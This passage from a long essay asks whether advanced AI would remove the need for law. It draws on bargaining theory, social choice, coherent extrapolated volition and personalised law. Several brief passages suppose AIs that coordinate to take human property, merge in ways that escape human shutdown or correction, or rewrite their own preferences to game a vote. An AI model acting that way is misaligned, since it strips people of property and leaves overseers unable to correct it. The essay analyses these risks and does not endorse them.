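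Fearon's other main explanation for war is broken promises. He compares some rivals to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that in the $100 dispute, whoever strikes first wins with probability 75%. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side, so each needs at least $55 to leave the other alone, but there is only $100 to share. Fearon doubts that this problem has often caused wars by itself. He thinks an advantage for the attacker more often worsens other causes of war by leaving fewer deals that both sides would accept.

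He considers shifts in power more important in practice. Suppose two sides, A and B, divide $100 every year, and each values a payment 10% less for every year it is delayed. War costs each side $100, and the winner takes the full $100 every year from then on, which is worth $1,000 in total today. A's chance of winning is 50% this year and will be 80% from next year.

- If B fights now, it can expect $500 minus the cost of $100, or $400.
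- If B waits, A can demand $90 a year from next year, since a war would then be worth only $100 to B, no more than $10 a year for ever. Even if A lets B have the whole $100 this year, waiting is worth only $190 to B.

So B attacks, even though neither side is mistaken or has secret information. A permanent even split would be worth $500 to each side, more than either can expect from war, but A cannot commit to keeping it once A is stronger.

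If A were a machine that could bind itself, this war need not happen, which is a strong point in favour of Yudkowsky and Soares. But B would need to verify A's promise before A became too strong. An AI could gain power much faster than a country, for example by copying itself onto more computers, so B might have little time to check.

Fearon takes disputes over things that can't be divided less seriously, because rivals can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery to avoid wars.

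### Making failure cheaper

More recent proposals are meant to limit the damage if bargaining fails. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves them all at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed an early version in unpublished work in 2016.

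One version replaces war with a simulation. The two sides bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the war and accept the result. They would not have to agree on what counts as fair. In Fearon's first example, the winner would still take the $100 but neither side would lose $20, so failing to agree would be worth $50 on average to each side instead of $30.

Surrogate goals redirect threats. Suppose an AI protects a library that a rival might threaten to burn. The AI could build a successor that also tries to keep a certain number from appearing on a screen, and that gives in to threats about the number as readily as to threats about the library. The rival would then do at least as well by threatening to display the number, which is easier than burning the library. If bargaining fails, the rival displays the number and the library survives.

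These ideas answer part of Kokotajlo's worry, since even incompatible commitments would do less damage. However, if failure is less harmful, each side may demand more than it would have dared to under the threat of a real war. DiGiovanni says that the other side may therefore refuse to take part unless it can check that the demands haven't risen. In the theory he describes, machines can verify what each would have done if the other had made a different commitment, which is harder than checking what a program will do next. The parties may also prefer different improvements, and would then have to bargain over which to adopt. A simulated war also requires both sides to agree on how strong each one is, and the leaders in Fearon's account want to exaggerate their strength.

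DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default, but not with overwhelming probability, because early choices could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal to limit further damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that giving each AI the right goals would not be enough and that people cannot safely leave the problem to the AIs. According to the paper, developers are better placed to coordinate before the systems exist, by making them compatible or by building one together.

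### Agreements that leave people out

Even if AIs could trust one another completely, people might be no safer. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two AIs that agree on which of them owns what and promise not to touch each other's property without a deal. The agreement doesn't require them to recognise human property. One AI could take things from people without looking like a thief to the other, just as a farmer who collects eggs doesn't look like a thief to the neighbours. People would also struggle to join agreements that rely on mutual inspection, because they could not propose a trustworthy design for a joint successor or tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

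This is bad for Hanson's retirees, but the two AIs would still have rules of property, even if they enforced them by inspection instead of through courts. Rules between AIs would be unnecessary only if the AIs merged completely or a singleton had beaten its rivals, and people would still need protection in either case.

Dai argued in a 2019 post that an AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals could hardly merge with one that does not, because the merged AI would either allow this control or not. If merging brings a large competitive advantage, AIs that remain under human control will miss out on it, and their owners will be under pressure to loosen that control.

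The comparison with hens holds only if no AI cares about people. Farmers object when someone mistreats a neighbour's dog, and human law protects some animals because people value them. If one powerful AI valued human property, others might have to respect that property to stay on good terms with it. People's safety would then depend on that AI's values and strength, much as Hume's weaker creatures depended on human kindness.

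Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has a different objection. He agrees that AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people, but expects this ability to improve gradually. AIs would then merge into larger groups step by step, and people could notice the harm while it was still limited and pull back. He also expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating, so people would not face a perfectly coordinated group of AIs while still in charge. In his view, law tends to emerge among agents of unequal power because even the strong usually do better under it than by fighting, and a group whose members cooperate unusually well does not have to overthrow the law.

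Barnett is right that AIs are unlikely to go from clumsy cooperation to perfect merging in one step. But gradual change can still be fast, and people can react only to what they can see. They could monitor agents that negotiated in plain English much more easily than agents that exchanged parts of their internal workings. A company whose agents won business by coordinating well would also be reluctant to restrict them unless its competitors did the same.

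## Social choice theory: whether intelligence ends disagreement about values

Machines that can prove they will keep their promises may still want different things. A defender of the no-rules claim can reply that minds that reason well enough would eventually agree. This reply is much stronger for disagreements about facts than for those about values.

Political arguments often mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. If one fears that relatives would pressure the old and the other doesn't, good evidence could settle their argument. It would not persuade a third person who thinks that ending a life is wrong even without any pressure.

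### Agreeing about facts

The mathematician Robert Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that rational people cannot have some kinds of disagreement about facts. A prior is the probability someone gives an event before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. If two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

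An example adapted from the paper shows why. A cat is in one of four rooms, each equally likely. Rooms 1 and 2 are downstairs, rooms 3 and 4 are upstairs, and only rooms 1 and 4 have heaters. Ann has heard which floor the cat is on, and Ben has looked in room 4. Each knows what the other checked, but they tell each other only how likely they think the cat is to be in a heated room. The cat is in room 1.

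1. Ann says 1/2. Ben learns nothing from this, because she would have said 1/2 whichever floor she had heard the cat on.
2. Ben says 1/3, since he has ruled out room 4 and only one of the other three rooms has a heater. If Ann had heard the cat upstairs, she would now know it was in room 3 and change her answer to 0.
3. Ann says 1/2 again. Ben concludes that the cat is downstairs and changes his answer to 1/2.

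They now agree, although neither has described any evidence. Machines could have such exchanges on thousands of questions in a second, so they would probably have fewer factual disputes with one another than people do.

The result depends on the shared prior. Aumann remarks that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly about probabilities. This might be evidence that their priors differ, though biased reasoning could also explain it. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies further assumptions in the proof, such as common knowledge that both people update their beliefs in the same standard way. Two AI systems from different companies might not meet these conditions, and exchanging evidence might not remove a difference in their priors.

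Even when every condition holds, the theorem covers only beliefs, not aims. Ann and Ben may agree that the cat is in room 1 while Ann wants to leave it by the heater and Ben wants it out of the house. Someone who believes in moral truths could treat "it is wrong to evict the cat" as another claim with a probability, and then Ann and Ben might have to agree about that too. But Ben could accept that evicting the cat is wrong and still prefer to do it.

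### Whether clever minds want the same things

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence might therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

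The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible and does not predict which ones people will build. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. Under either version, every powerful machine could still happen to share the same decent values, but intelligence alone would not guarantee it.

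Philosophers who expect good reasoners to converge usually mean more by "reason" than skill at achieving goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, however skillfully the man acted on it. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories agree. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), tied moral facts to what people would all want if they were fully rational. If either is right, a sufficiently reasonable machine and person might reach the same moral view.

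Bostrom replies that a machine could be brilliant at planning and still lack whatever faculty people need to understand moral facts. This protects his thesis, but the hopeful philosophers could still be right, because if such a faculty exists, engineers might be able to build it in.

Forethought doubts that even this would be enough. If moral truth exists, it may be so strange that people do not want to follow it. Someone who suspects that a moral argument would compel them to give away their savings can decline to hear it. If moral beliefs don't compel anyone to act, people can accept the argument and keep their savings. And if there is no moral truth, people who begin with different intuitions have little reason to reach the same values. Two people who agree that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which of the many possible experiences is best.

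People already agree widely that health and wealth are good, but this may not mean that their values are converging, because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want would both start by curing painful diseases. Given enough power, the first might turn people into beings who feel constant bliss and want hardly anything, which the second might consider a disaster. More capable technology can therefore widen a disagreement that hardly mattered before.

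Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, but after a hundred miles, a small difference in direction will have taken them far apart. The comparison assumes that nothing attracts both walkers to the same destination, which Parfit would dispute.

Past moral progress is weak evidence for either side. Some agreement came from pressure, as when the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long conflict with the US government. Much of the progress against discrimination came from protests by its victims, and chickens in factory farms can't protest. Still, many people changed their minds about slavery when they heard good arguments against it, so its abolition was not only a change of fashion. Nobody knows how much more agreement better reasoners could reach this way.

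### When everyone's wishes are known

People might not need to agree if a machine had exact information about what everyone wanted and could work out the best decision for them. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara own a lake together and can choose only one use for it, and the machine has their true rankings of the possible uses.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Nature reserve | Fish farm | Reservoir |
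| Ben | Fish farm | Reservoir | Nature reserve |
| Cara | Reservoir | Nature reserve | Fish farm |

Ann and Cara prefer the reserve to the fish farm, Ann and Ben prefer the fish farm to the reservoir, and Ben and Cara prefer the reservoir to the reserve. So whatever the machine chooses, two of the three owners will agree on another use they prefer. If they vote on two uses first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the result.

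This is Condorcet's paradox, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. It is not very common in small cases, occurring one time in eighteen when three voters rank three options at random. But it is hard to avoid when selfish voters divide a fixed sum by majority rule, because some pair of voters can always do better by voting for a different split, as with the two factories and the laundry.

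In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem goes far beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists his conditions for a procedure that turns people's rankings into a ranking for the group:

- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking and never a cycle.
- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works for any rankings people may have.
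- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone ranks the reserve above the fish farm, the group does too.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single person whose strict preferences the group must always follow.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: whether the group ranks the reserve above the fish farm depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, so faster computers cannot find one.

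People can still make reasonable decisions by giving up one of the conditions, and sometimes that can be unrestricted domain. If the owners disagreed only about how much water to keep in the lake, and each liked a level less the further it was from their favourite, majority voting would produce no cycle. The political economist Duncan Black proved a general version of this. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, observes that the rankings in Condorcet's paradox don't fit this pattern, however the options are lined up. Value disagreements often involve several issues at once, so people cannot always arrange the options along one line.

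Another possibility is to give up independence and award points, say 2 for a first place and 1 for a second. On a larger lake with five owners, three might rank the reserve first, the fish farm second and the reservoir last, while two rank the fish farm first, the reserve second and the reservoir last. The reserve wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer the fish farm put the reserve last instead, the fish farm wins by 7 points to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about whether the reserve is better than the fish farm.

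The fish farmers therefore have a reason to lie. Here they have to act together, but the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that under almost every voting rule, a single voter can sometimes gain by lying. Their theorem covers any rule that picks one winner without using chance, lets voters rank the options in any order, and allows at least three options to win. The only exception is a rule under which one person dictates the result.

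A machine that could read minds would catch such lies, but it might not stop a voter that could rewrite its own wishes. Bostrom notes that an AI might adopt a new final goal so that others can see it will honour a deal. An AI could also make itself sincerely hate the nature reserve until the vote was over. The owners would then need a rule for when a changed preference counts.

### Measuring how much people care

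Arrow's procedures use only rankings, so they treat a mild preference the same as a desperate one. Arrow thought that comparing the strength of different people's preferences was meaningless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen argued that comparisons of people's welfare may be justifiable and even necessary when a planner ranks options for society. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, introduce the theory that such comparisons make possible.

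This does escape Arrow's theorem, and AI might make it much more practical. Suppose a machine can measure how well off each of the three original owners would be under each plan, on a scale from 0 to 10 that means the same for everyone.

| | Nature reserve | Fish farm | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Cara | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 18 | 19 | 15 |
| Lowest score | 4 | 1 | 3 |

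The scores fit the earlier rankings, but the cycle is gone. If the machine maximises the total, it chooses the fish farm. If it tries to make the worst-off owner as well off as possible, it chooses the nature reserve. Suppose Cara has two children who feel just as she does. If the machine counts people instead of owners, the reservoir wins with 29 points, against 28 for the reserve and 21 for the fish farm.

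So three defensible ways of weighing the same facts give three different answers. More accurate measurements would not settle whether Cara's children should count or whether Ben's large gain makes up for Cara's loss. Somebody has to decide that, if only by writing the machine's program. AIs that could copy themselves would disagree even more about who counts, because a thousand copies might each have a sincere claim to a separate score.

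### Deciding without agreement

Kavka's angels disagreed because of the burdens of judgment, which Rawls listed in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Evidence is often complicated and conflicting. People who agree on what is relevant may weigh it differently, and vague concepts leave hard cases open. People's experiences over their whole lives affect how they judge. A question may have good moral arguments on both sides, and no society has room for every way of life that people value.

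A superintelligence could help most with the evidence. It could also define vague terms more precisely, though people might disagree about which definition of a word like "cruelty" to adopt. Machines' judgments could also differ with their experience, if companies trained them on different data and rewarded them for different behaviour. Intelligence would help least with the last burden, because a valley can't be both a wilderness and a city.

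In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that such disagreement leads to politics when people still feel the need for a common decision about what to do. He calls this combination the "circumstances of politics", a phrase modelled on Rawls's "circumstances of justice". Both conditions are necessary, because people who agreed could simply act, and people who needed no common decision could go their own way. Waldron defends majority voting as a way to reach a decision while giving each person's view equal weight.

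Voters may also disagree about whether to use majority voting, and a second vote to settle that would need its own voting rule. Even so, refusing to choose a procedure still results in a decision. If the owners of the lake never settle on a plan, the lake stays as it is, which may suit Ann very well. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists Economists and Calculators* makes the general point that societies make such choices anyway, even if only through disorganised processes.

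AI might help people find common ground, and a later section covers experiments with AI mediators. But a defender of the no-rules claim has to show that AI would either end the disagreement or make a common decision unnecessary.

### Acting on what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should start by working out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so a helpful AI would conclude that Fred really wants box B. The AI would treat harder questions the same way, by predicting what people would decide after they had learned more, argued with one another and outgrown attitudes they were ashamed of.

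The plan would deal well with disagreements that come from ignorance or confusion. For other disagreements, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act only where people's improved wishes agreed, and to require more agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent a harm. It should leave options open where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, and shut down safely if people's wishes prove too chaotic to predict. This caution is sensible, but it would leave many of the most divisive questions unanswered. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values will not converge as one of the proposal's main problems, and adds that Yudkowsky considered it obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

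The AI would also have to weigh people's preferences against one another. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote. He suggested that a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Judging that requires the kind of comparison that gave three answers for the lake, and the programmers would have to choose a method before the AI could ask anyone else. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different starting definitions might lead to different final results.

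In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to protect minorities by programming in a list of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of any ten wrong. He thought this left a real possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. The programmers might appoint a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off if it was terrible, but could not edit the outcome. An off switch is a serious limit on power, and people would need to agree on who should hold it.

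In Yudkowsky's plan, the AI's first task was to find out what people wanted next, which might be a constitution or a legislative procedure. He did not claim that this would lead to a world without rules, and he guessed that people would want a bill of rights. He imagined a pleasant world with a few background rules that everyone could learn and that worked more like laws of nature than legal regulations. Such rules would not need police to enforce them, but making them for everybody would still be governance.

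### Trading between moral views

People with different values can sometimes make deals that both regard as moral improvements. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, both think the world has improved, without either having to persuade the other.

Such moral trades could be very valuable in a rich future. Suppose one group wants beings to be as happy as possible, another wants them to be as wise as possible, and each controls half of all resources. If they act separately, each gets 50% of what it could achieve with all the resources. They could instead create a society of beings who are both happy and wise. If that gave each group 90% of what it could achieve with all the resources, both would be much better off. Forethought expects superintelligent advisers to find many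 deals like this and make contracts that nobody can break.

Some moral views leave little to trade. Two groups that each want everyone to worship a different god can't combine their aims as the other groups did. If each also thinks that twice as much worship is twice as good, neither will ever have enough to willingly share the rest. Forethought observes that there might be more to gain from a trade between either group and a person who mainly cares about the environment than from a trade between the two groups. Similar values can therefore make a compromise harder. Other parties, like Kavka's angel who objected to experiments on monkeys, may refuse to trade at all.

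Threats are a more serious danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her some of his resources. He loses resources if he agrees, and the animals suffer if he refuses and she carries out the threat. The more someone cares about strangers, the more opportunities others have to exploit that concern. Forethought thinks that even a small number of carried-out threats could destroy much of the value of the future on many moral views. A rule against threats would help, but Forethought is not sure that all parties would accept a legal system that prevented them, or that such a system would last.

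Like Coase's bargains, moral trade depends on who holds which rights at the start. A majority could forbid an activity it cares little about, even though a minority cares about it enormously and would have paid to keep it. Timing also matters, because people who are still poor may accept a comfortable life in exchange for their claim on distant galaxies, but some may want the galaxies for themselves once they are very rich. Bargaining early or late could therefore lead to very different worlds, and somebody has to decide when it takes place.

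### Giving each view its own territory

Dividing territory is meant to remove the other half of Waldron's circumstances, the need for a common decision. Forethought imagines that most people want a pleasant world along familiar lines, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible in the universe. The first group could have the Milky Way, and the second could have every other reachable galaxy. Each would get almost everything it wants without agreeing with the other about what is good.

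This is the most promising of the three proposals, because it does not require anyone to change their mind or combine their aims. It works best when one side is satisfied with a limited amount. If two groups each want as many galaxies as possible, each one's gain is the other's loss, and they need a rule for dividing the galaxies. Giving each moral view an equal share would encourage groups to split in two, while giving each person an equal share would encourage groups to have more children or make copies of themselves.

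Some values also extend beyond any border. A person who thinks animal suffering is terrible will still care about it in someone else's galaxy. And the two congregations cannot each have the same sacred hill to themselves, though they might take turns using it.

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a similar arrangement on a smaller scale in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People would form whatever communities they liked and could leave any they disliked. Nozick allowed for a central authority to stop communities from invading one another and to protect the right to leave. A child who has never heard of another way of life can make little use of that right, so the communities would also have to agree on what every child must learn.

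Yudkowsky considered an extreme version, in which a superintelligence gives every individual whatever they would want on reflection. He rejected it as a starting point because the programmers would first have to define what an individual is and how individuals may affect one another. If they made a mistake, nobody would have the authority to correct it later. He argued that people could always choose separate domains through a common decision, but could not get back to a common decision if they began with completely separate domains. He also worried that, because a six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, an AI that respected only the baby's own wishes might help it grow into a very powerful infant.

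Even adults who left one another alone might need a few shared laws. Yudkowsky describes a rule that lets anyone with a computer do anything on it, including creating beings with feelings and torturing them. The people who voted for this rule would not suffer from it. To forbid such torture, the separate territories would need a common standard for which programs can feel pain, and a way to inspect computers whose owners want to keep them private.

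## Replacing general rules with a wise decision-maker

The arrangements considered so far leave decisions with many parties, who need rules to live alongside one another. Another approach would hand the decisions to a mind capable enough to judge every case on its merits. Vincent Chiao, then a professor at the University of Toronto, explained the reasoning for this approach in *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a lecture in Oxford on 16 February 2024.

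Chiao argues that the value of governing people by law depends on what people happen to be like. General rules help because people can take in and remember only so much, are prone to bias and favouritism, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. A housing officer with a thousand applications can't study every family closely, so she uses a points table. The table also makes it harder for her to put her cousin first, and if every office uses it, families know where they stand without visiting each one. An officer who knew everything about every family, had no favourites and could direct all the offices at once would have less use for a table. Chiao calls the rule of law a social technology whose value may diminish as other technologies take over its functions, though he does not claim that its value would fall to nothing.

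In Plato's dialogue *Statesman*, a visitor compares law to a stubborn, ignorant man who lets nobody question his orders, even when someone has found something better. He says a doctor who left written instructions before a long journey would be foolish to insist on them if he came home early and found that the patient's condition had changed. The visitor still recommends strict laws for real cities because they have no ruler as skilled at governing as the doctor is at medicine, but a superintelligence might have that skill.

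Chiao's point about memory is hard to dispute. Coglianese, in *Moving Toward Personalized Law*, notes that rules spare officials from deciding every case individually, but fit some cases badly because they generalise. A minimum driving age of 17 stops some careful sixteen-year-olds from driving and allows some reckless adults to. A machine that could assess everyone would not need the age limit. The point about coordination holds only if one machine directs everybody, since separate superintelligences would still have to coordinate.

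His list covers the weaknesses of people who decide and act. But rules that limit power exist because the people under a ruler have no other way to stop him, and giving the ruler a better memory doesn't change that.

### Commands for every case

Lawyers often use "rule" in a narrower sense than the one used so far. For them, a speed limit of 60 km/h is a rule because it is precise, while an order to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* uses Montana's "reasonable speed" law as an example of a standard. Montana dropped its numerical daytime limit for cars in the 1990s, and in 1998 the state's supreme court struck down the replacement as too vague. The patrolman in that case had ticketed a man for driving at 85 miles an hour but gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable.

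Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that technology will make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would state a goal, such as fewer road deaths without unacceptable delays, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, one for every situation. When a driver faced a legal choice, a machine would send her the command for her situation. This command, which they call a micro-directive, would be as clear as a rule and as well fitted to the case as a standard. In later work, they apply the idea to contracts. The parties would agree only on broad aims, and software would work out the actual terms when the contract had to be performed, much as a passenger names a destination and lets a self-driving car choose the lane.

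Alarie (2016), in *The Path of the Law*, called the end point of such developments the "legal singularity", with tax law as his main example. At first, taxpayers would be able to query a system of complex rules before acting, instead of waiting for a court to apply a vague standard afterwards. Tax systems would then become far more complex but also more precise. Eventually, the law would specify an answer to every question and stay roughly in equilibrium.

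Alarie and his colleague Abdi Aidid turned this into a book in 2023. The University of Toronto's article about the book, *The Legal Singularity*, reports that both have worked for Blue J Legal, a company Alarie co-founded whose software answers questions about tax and employment law. Alarie regards the singularity as a continuing process that would help lawyers and judges do better work, not replace them. The singularity is nearly the opposite of the no-rules claim, because it would bring far more law than exists now, in a form that only machines could read in full.

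In a 2022 article for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat propose varying the law from person to person, so that judges would no longer ignore who the parties are. They argue that the law could demand more care from people who create greater risks, just as doctors already adapt treatment to the patient.

### A speed limit and a computed speed

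A simple model, with invented numbers, compares a fixed limit with computed speeds on one stretch of road. An hour of travel time is worth $20, so at *v* km/h each kilometre costs 20/*v* dollars in time. Crashes cost an average of *bv*² dollars per kilometre, counting harm to everyone, where *b* measures how risky the car, the driver and the weather are. The total cost per kilometre is

20/*v* + *bv*²,

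which is lowest when *v*³ = 10/*b*.

For an alert driver with good tyres on a dry day, *b* is 0.00001 and the best speed is 100 km/h. For a driver with worn tyres in the rain, *b* is eight times higher and the best speed is 50 km/h. If each kind of driver makes up half the traffic and everyone must have the same limit, the best limit is about 60 km/h.

| | Cost per km at 60 km/h | Computed speed | Cost per km at computed speed |
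|---|---|---|---|
| Good tyres, dry road | 36.9 cents | 100 km/h | 30.0 cents |
| Worn tyres, rain | 62.1 cents | 50 km/h | 60.0 cents |
| Average | 49.5 cents | | 45.0 cents |

Computing the speeds saves about 9%, mostly because the safer driver no longer has to drive very slowly. A better model with thousands of variables would presumably save more.

The formula also forces lawmakers to specify choices that they can leave vague when they put up a sign. If they counted crash harm twice as heavily, the two speeds would fall to about 79 and 40. If the machine valued each person's time by hourly wage, someone earning $160 an hour could drive twice as fast as someone earning $20 in the same conditions. Most people would object to that, and more data would not settle whether they were right. In *Why Personalized Law?*, Eidenmueller (2021) connects personalised law with welfarism, the view that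 only people's welfare matters, and considers that view highly problematic. He would rather have the state control the personalising that powerful companies already do.

Pedestrians use speed limits too. A pedestrian who sees a car 100 metres away has 6 seconds to cross if it is doing 60 km/h, but only 3.6 seconds if it is doing 100. A single limit lets her make a fair guess at how long she has. If a machine computes a speed for each car instead, it has to warn her too, or slow the car when she steps out.

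If the machine controls the car, the driver no longer receives a command. Endicott and Yeung (2021) contrast the rule of law with this kind of "technological management". A father rushing a bleeding child to hospital could break a speed limit and explain himself later, but he would not have that choice if the car enforced the limit. A wise machine would presumably let him speed, so his safety would depend on whether its designers had anticipated his situation or the machine could recognize it without them.

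### Whether a computed command is a rule

"Drive at 50 now" does not fit the definition of a rule as a general standard that people know in advance, because it addresses one driver, who learns of it only when it arrives. Another article for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law argues that because law consists of general norms, personalising it means getting rid of it, and that this cannot be a good general strategy for governing.

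But the command comes from something more general. If lawmakers fixed Casey and Niblett's catalogue in advance and let people consult it, the catalogue would be one enormous rule listing what to do in each situation. The speed formula is also a rule, but a short one. Anyone who knew the value of *b* could use it to work out her speed before leaving home.

A realistic catalogue would be much harder to know. Ten features of the car, driver and road, with ten possible values each, give ten billion situations, and reading them at one per second would take more than 300 years. In *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, Weber (2020) imagines software so complex that people can find out what the law requires only by running it. They could still ask about their own case, but they could not check the whole system by reading it.

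If the machine may also change the formula at will, people can know in advance only that they must obey the machine. That is still a rule, but it is the one an absolute monarch's subjects live under. Noam Kolt argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that rules which adapt in real time would lack the generality and publicity that law requires, and would amount to arbitrary power.

### Planning and contesting

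People make plans that depend on what the law will require later. On a road with a 60 km/h limit, a driver knows that 120 kilometres will take two hours. If the machine may set any speed from 50 to 100 km/h, the trip will take between 1 hour 12 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes. A good forecast would narrow this range, and an instant answer is more useful to most people than a statute that only lawyers understand. But instant answers help less with a decision such as building a house, because the house's value depends on planning law twenty years from now. The machine could promise not to change the relevant requirements during that time, but if it promised this to everyone who built a house, it would have made a rule.

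Weber distinguishes two uses of predictable law. The first, which he traces to Thomas Hobbes, is to let people arrange their affairs, and he agrees that the legal singularity would do this well. The second, which he traces to John Locke, is to restrain rulers, who have to announce laws that people can understand and give reasons that people can dispute. A black box with perfect answers would help people plan, but it wouldn't give them reasons they could dispute.

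Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Markou (2026) mentions in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, shows what can go wrong when people cannot easily dispute a computed decision. In the late 2010s the Australian government used automated calculations to claim back welfare payments. The system often spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits seemed to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no job. The government then demanded money that she did not owe and left her to prove the mistake. A superintelligence would not make such a crude mistake, but it might still rely on an assumption that was wrong for a few people, and they would be the most likely to notice.

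Markou argues that computing the law would move discretion into the choice of training data, features, thresholds and exceptions rather than remove it. In the speed model, the person who sets *b* has more power over drivers than a traffic judge does.

Markou reports a good reply from Aidid and Alarie, which is that uncertain law already favours people who can afford lawyers. They cite studies of American federal courts in which ordinary legal reasoning produced predictable injustices, particularly for women and people of colour. Their own models predict rulings on one doctrine in American tax law with more than 90% accuracy. Markou accepts that courts are slow, costly and unequal, but doubts that such models would fix this, because ordinary people have even less access to the companies and contracts behind the models than to courts.

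Markou also questions whether a system built on prediction could develop the law. In earlier work, he and Simon Deakin distinguished correcting past errors, which machine learning can imitate, from stretching old principles to cover new situations. The House of Lords did the latter in 1932, in the case of May Donoghue, who said she had found a snail in a bottle of ginger beer that a friend had bought for her. She had no contract with the manufacturer, and earlier judges had mostly rejected such claims, so a model trained on their decisions would probably have predicted that she would lose. The Lords decided by three to two that the manufacturer owed her a duty of care, and much of the modern law of negligence grew from their ruling. This objection is serious for prediction software but less so for a superintelligence, which might think of the new principle itself.

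### Being at someone's mercy

*The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024), a comment on Ben-Shahar and Porat's book, defends uniform rules because they can protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect. A majority that hates a 40 km/h limit will soon vote it out if it applies to everybody, but most voters will never notice a limit that applies only to recent immigrants. If limits are personalized, an immigrant who compares hers with a neighbour's cannot tell whether they differ because of her origins or her tyres. An auditor with all the data could probably tell, and might catch bias that police officers now get away with, but only if somebody had the power to appoint the auditor and act on the findings.

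Even fair and wise commands might leave people at the ruler's mercy. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, think a person is free only if nobody has unchecked power over her. They give the example of a slave with a kind master, who never beats him and lets him go where he likes. The master could do otherwise tomorrow, so the slave watches the master's moods and avoids annoying him. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt similarly distinguishes the rule of law from rule by law, in which law is merely a tool of whoever makes or applies it.

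A defender can reply that the slave is nervous because human masters have moods. Nobody would have reason to fawn on a superintelligence that had no moods and ignored flattery. Republicans answer that the slave's good treatment would still be a favour rather than a right. This may not convince readers who care only about how well people's lives go. But even they have reason to want a check on the ruler, because its character could change, and without a check nobody could do anything about it.

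Imperfect enforcement gives people an informal check on the law. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that AI agents could detect and punish even the smallest offence, which would end civil disobedience. In 1960, Black students in the American South sat down at lunch counters reserved for white customers and stayed. Perfect enforcement would have kept them from sitting down. People who wanted to challenge a law in court might likewise be punished before a judge heard their case.

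### AI agents as users of law

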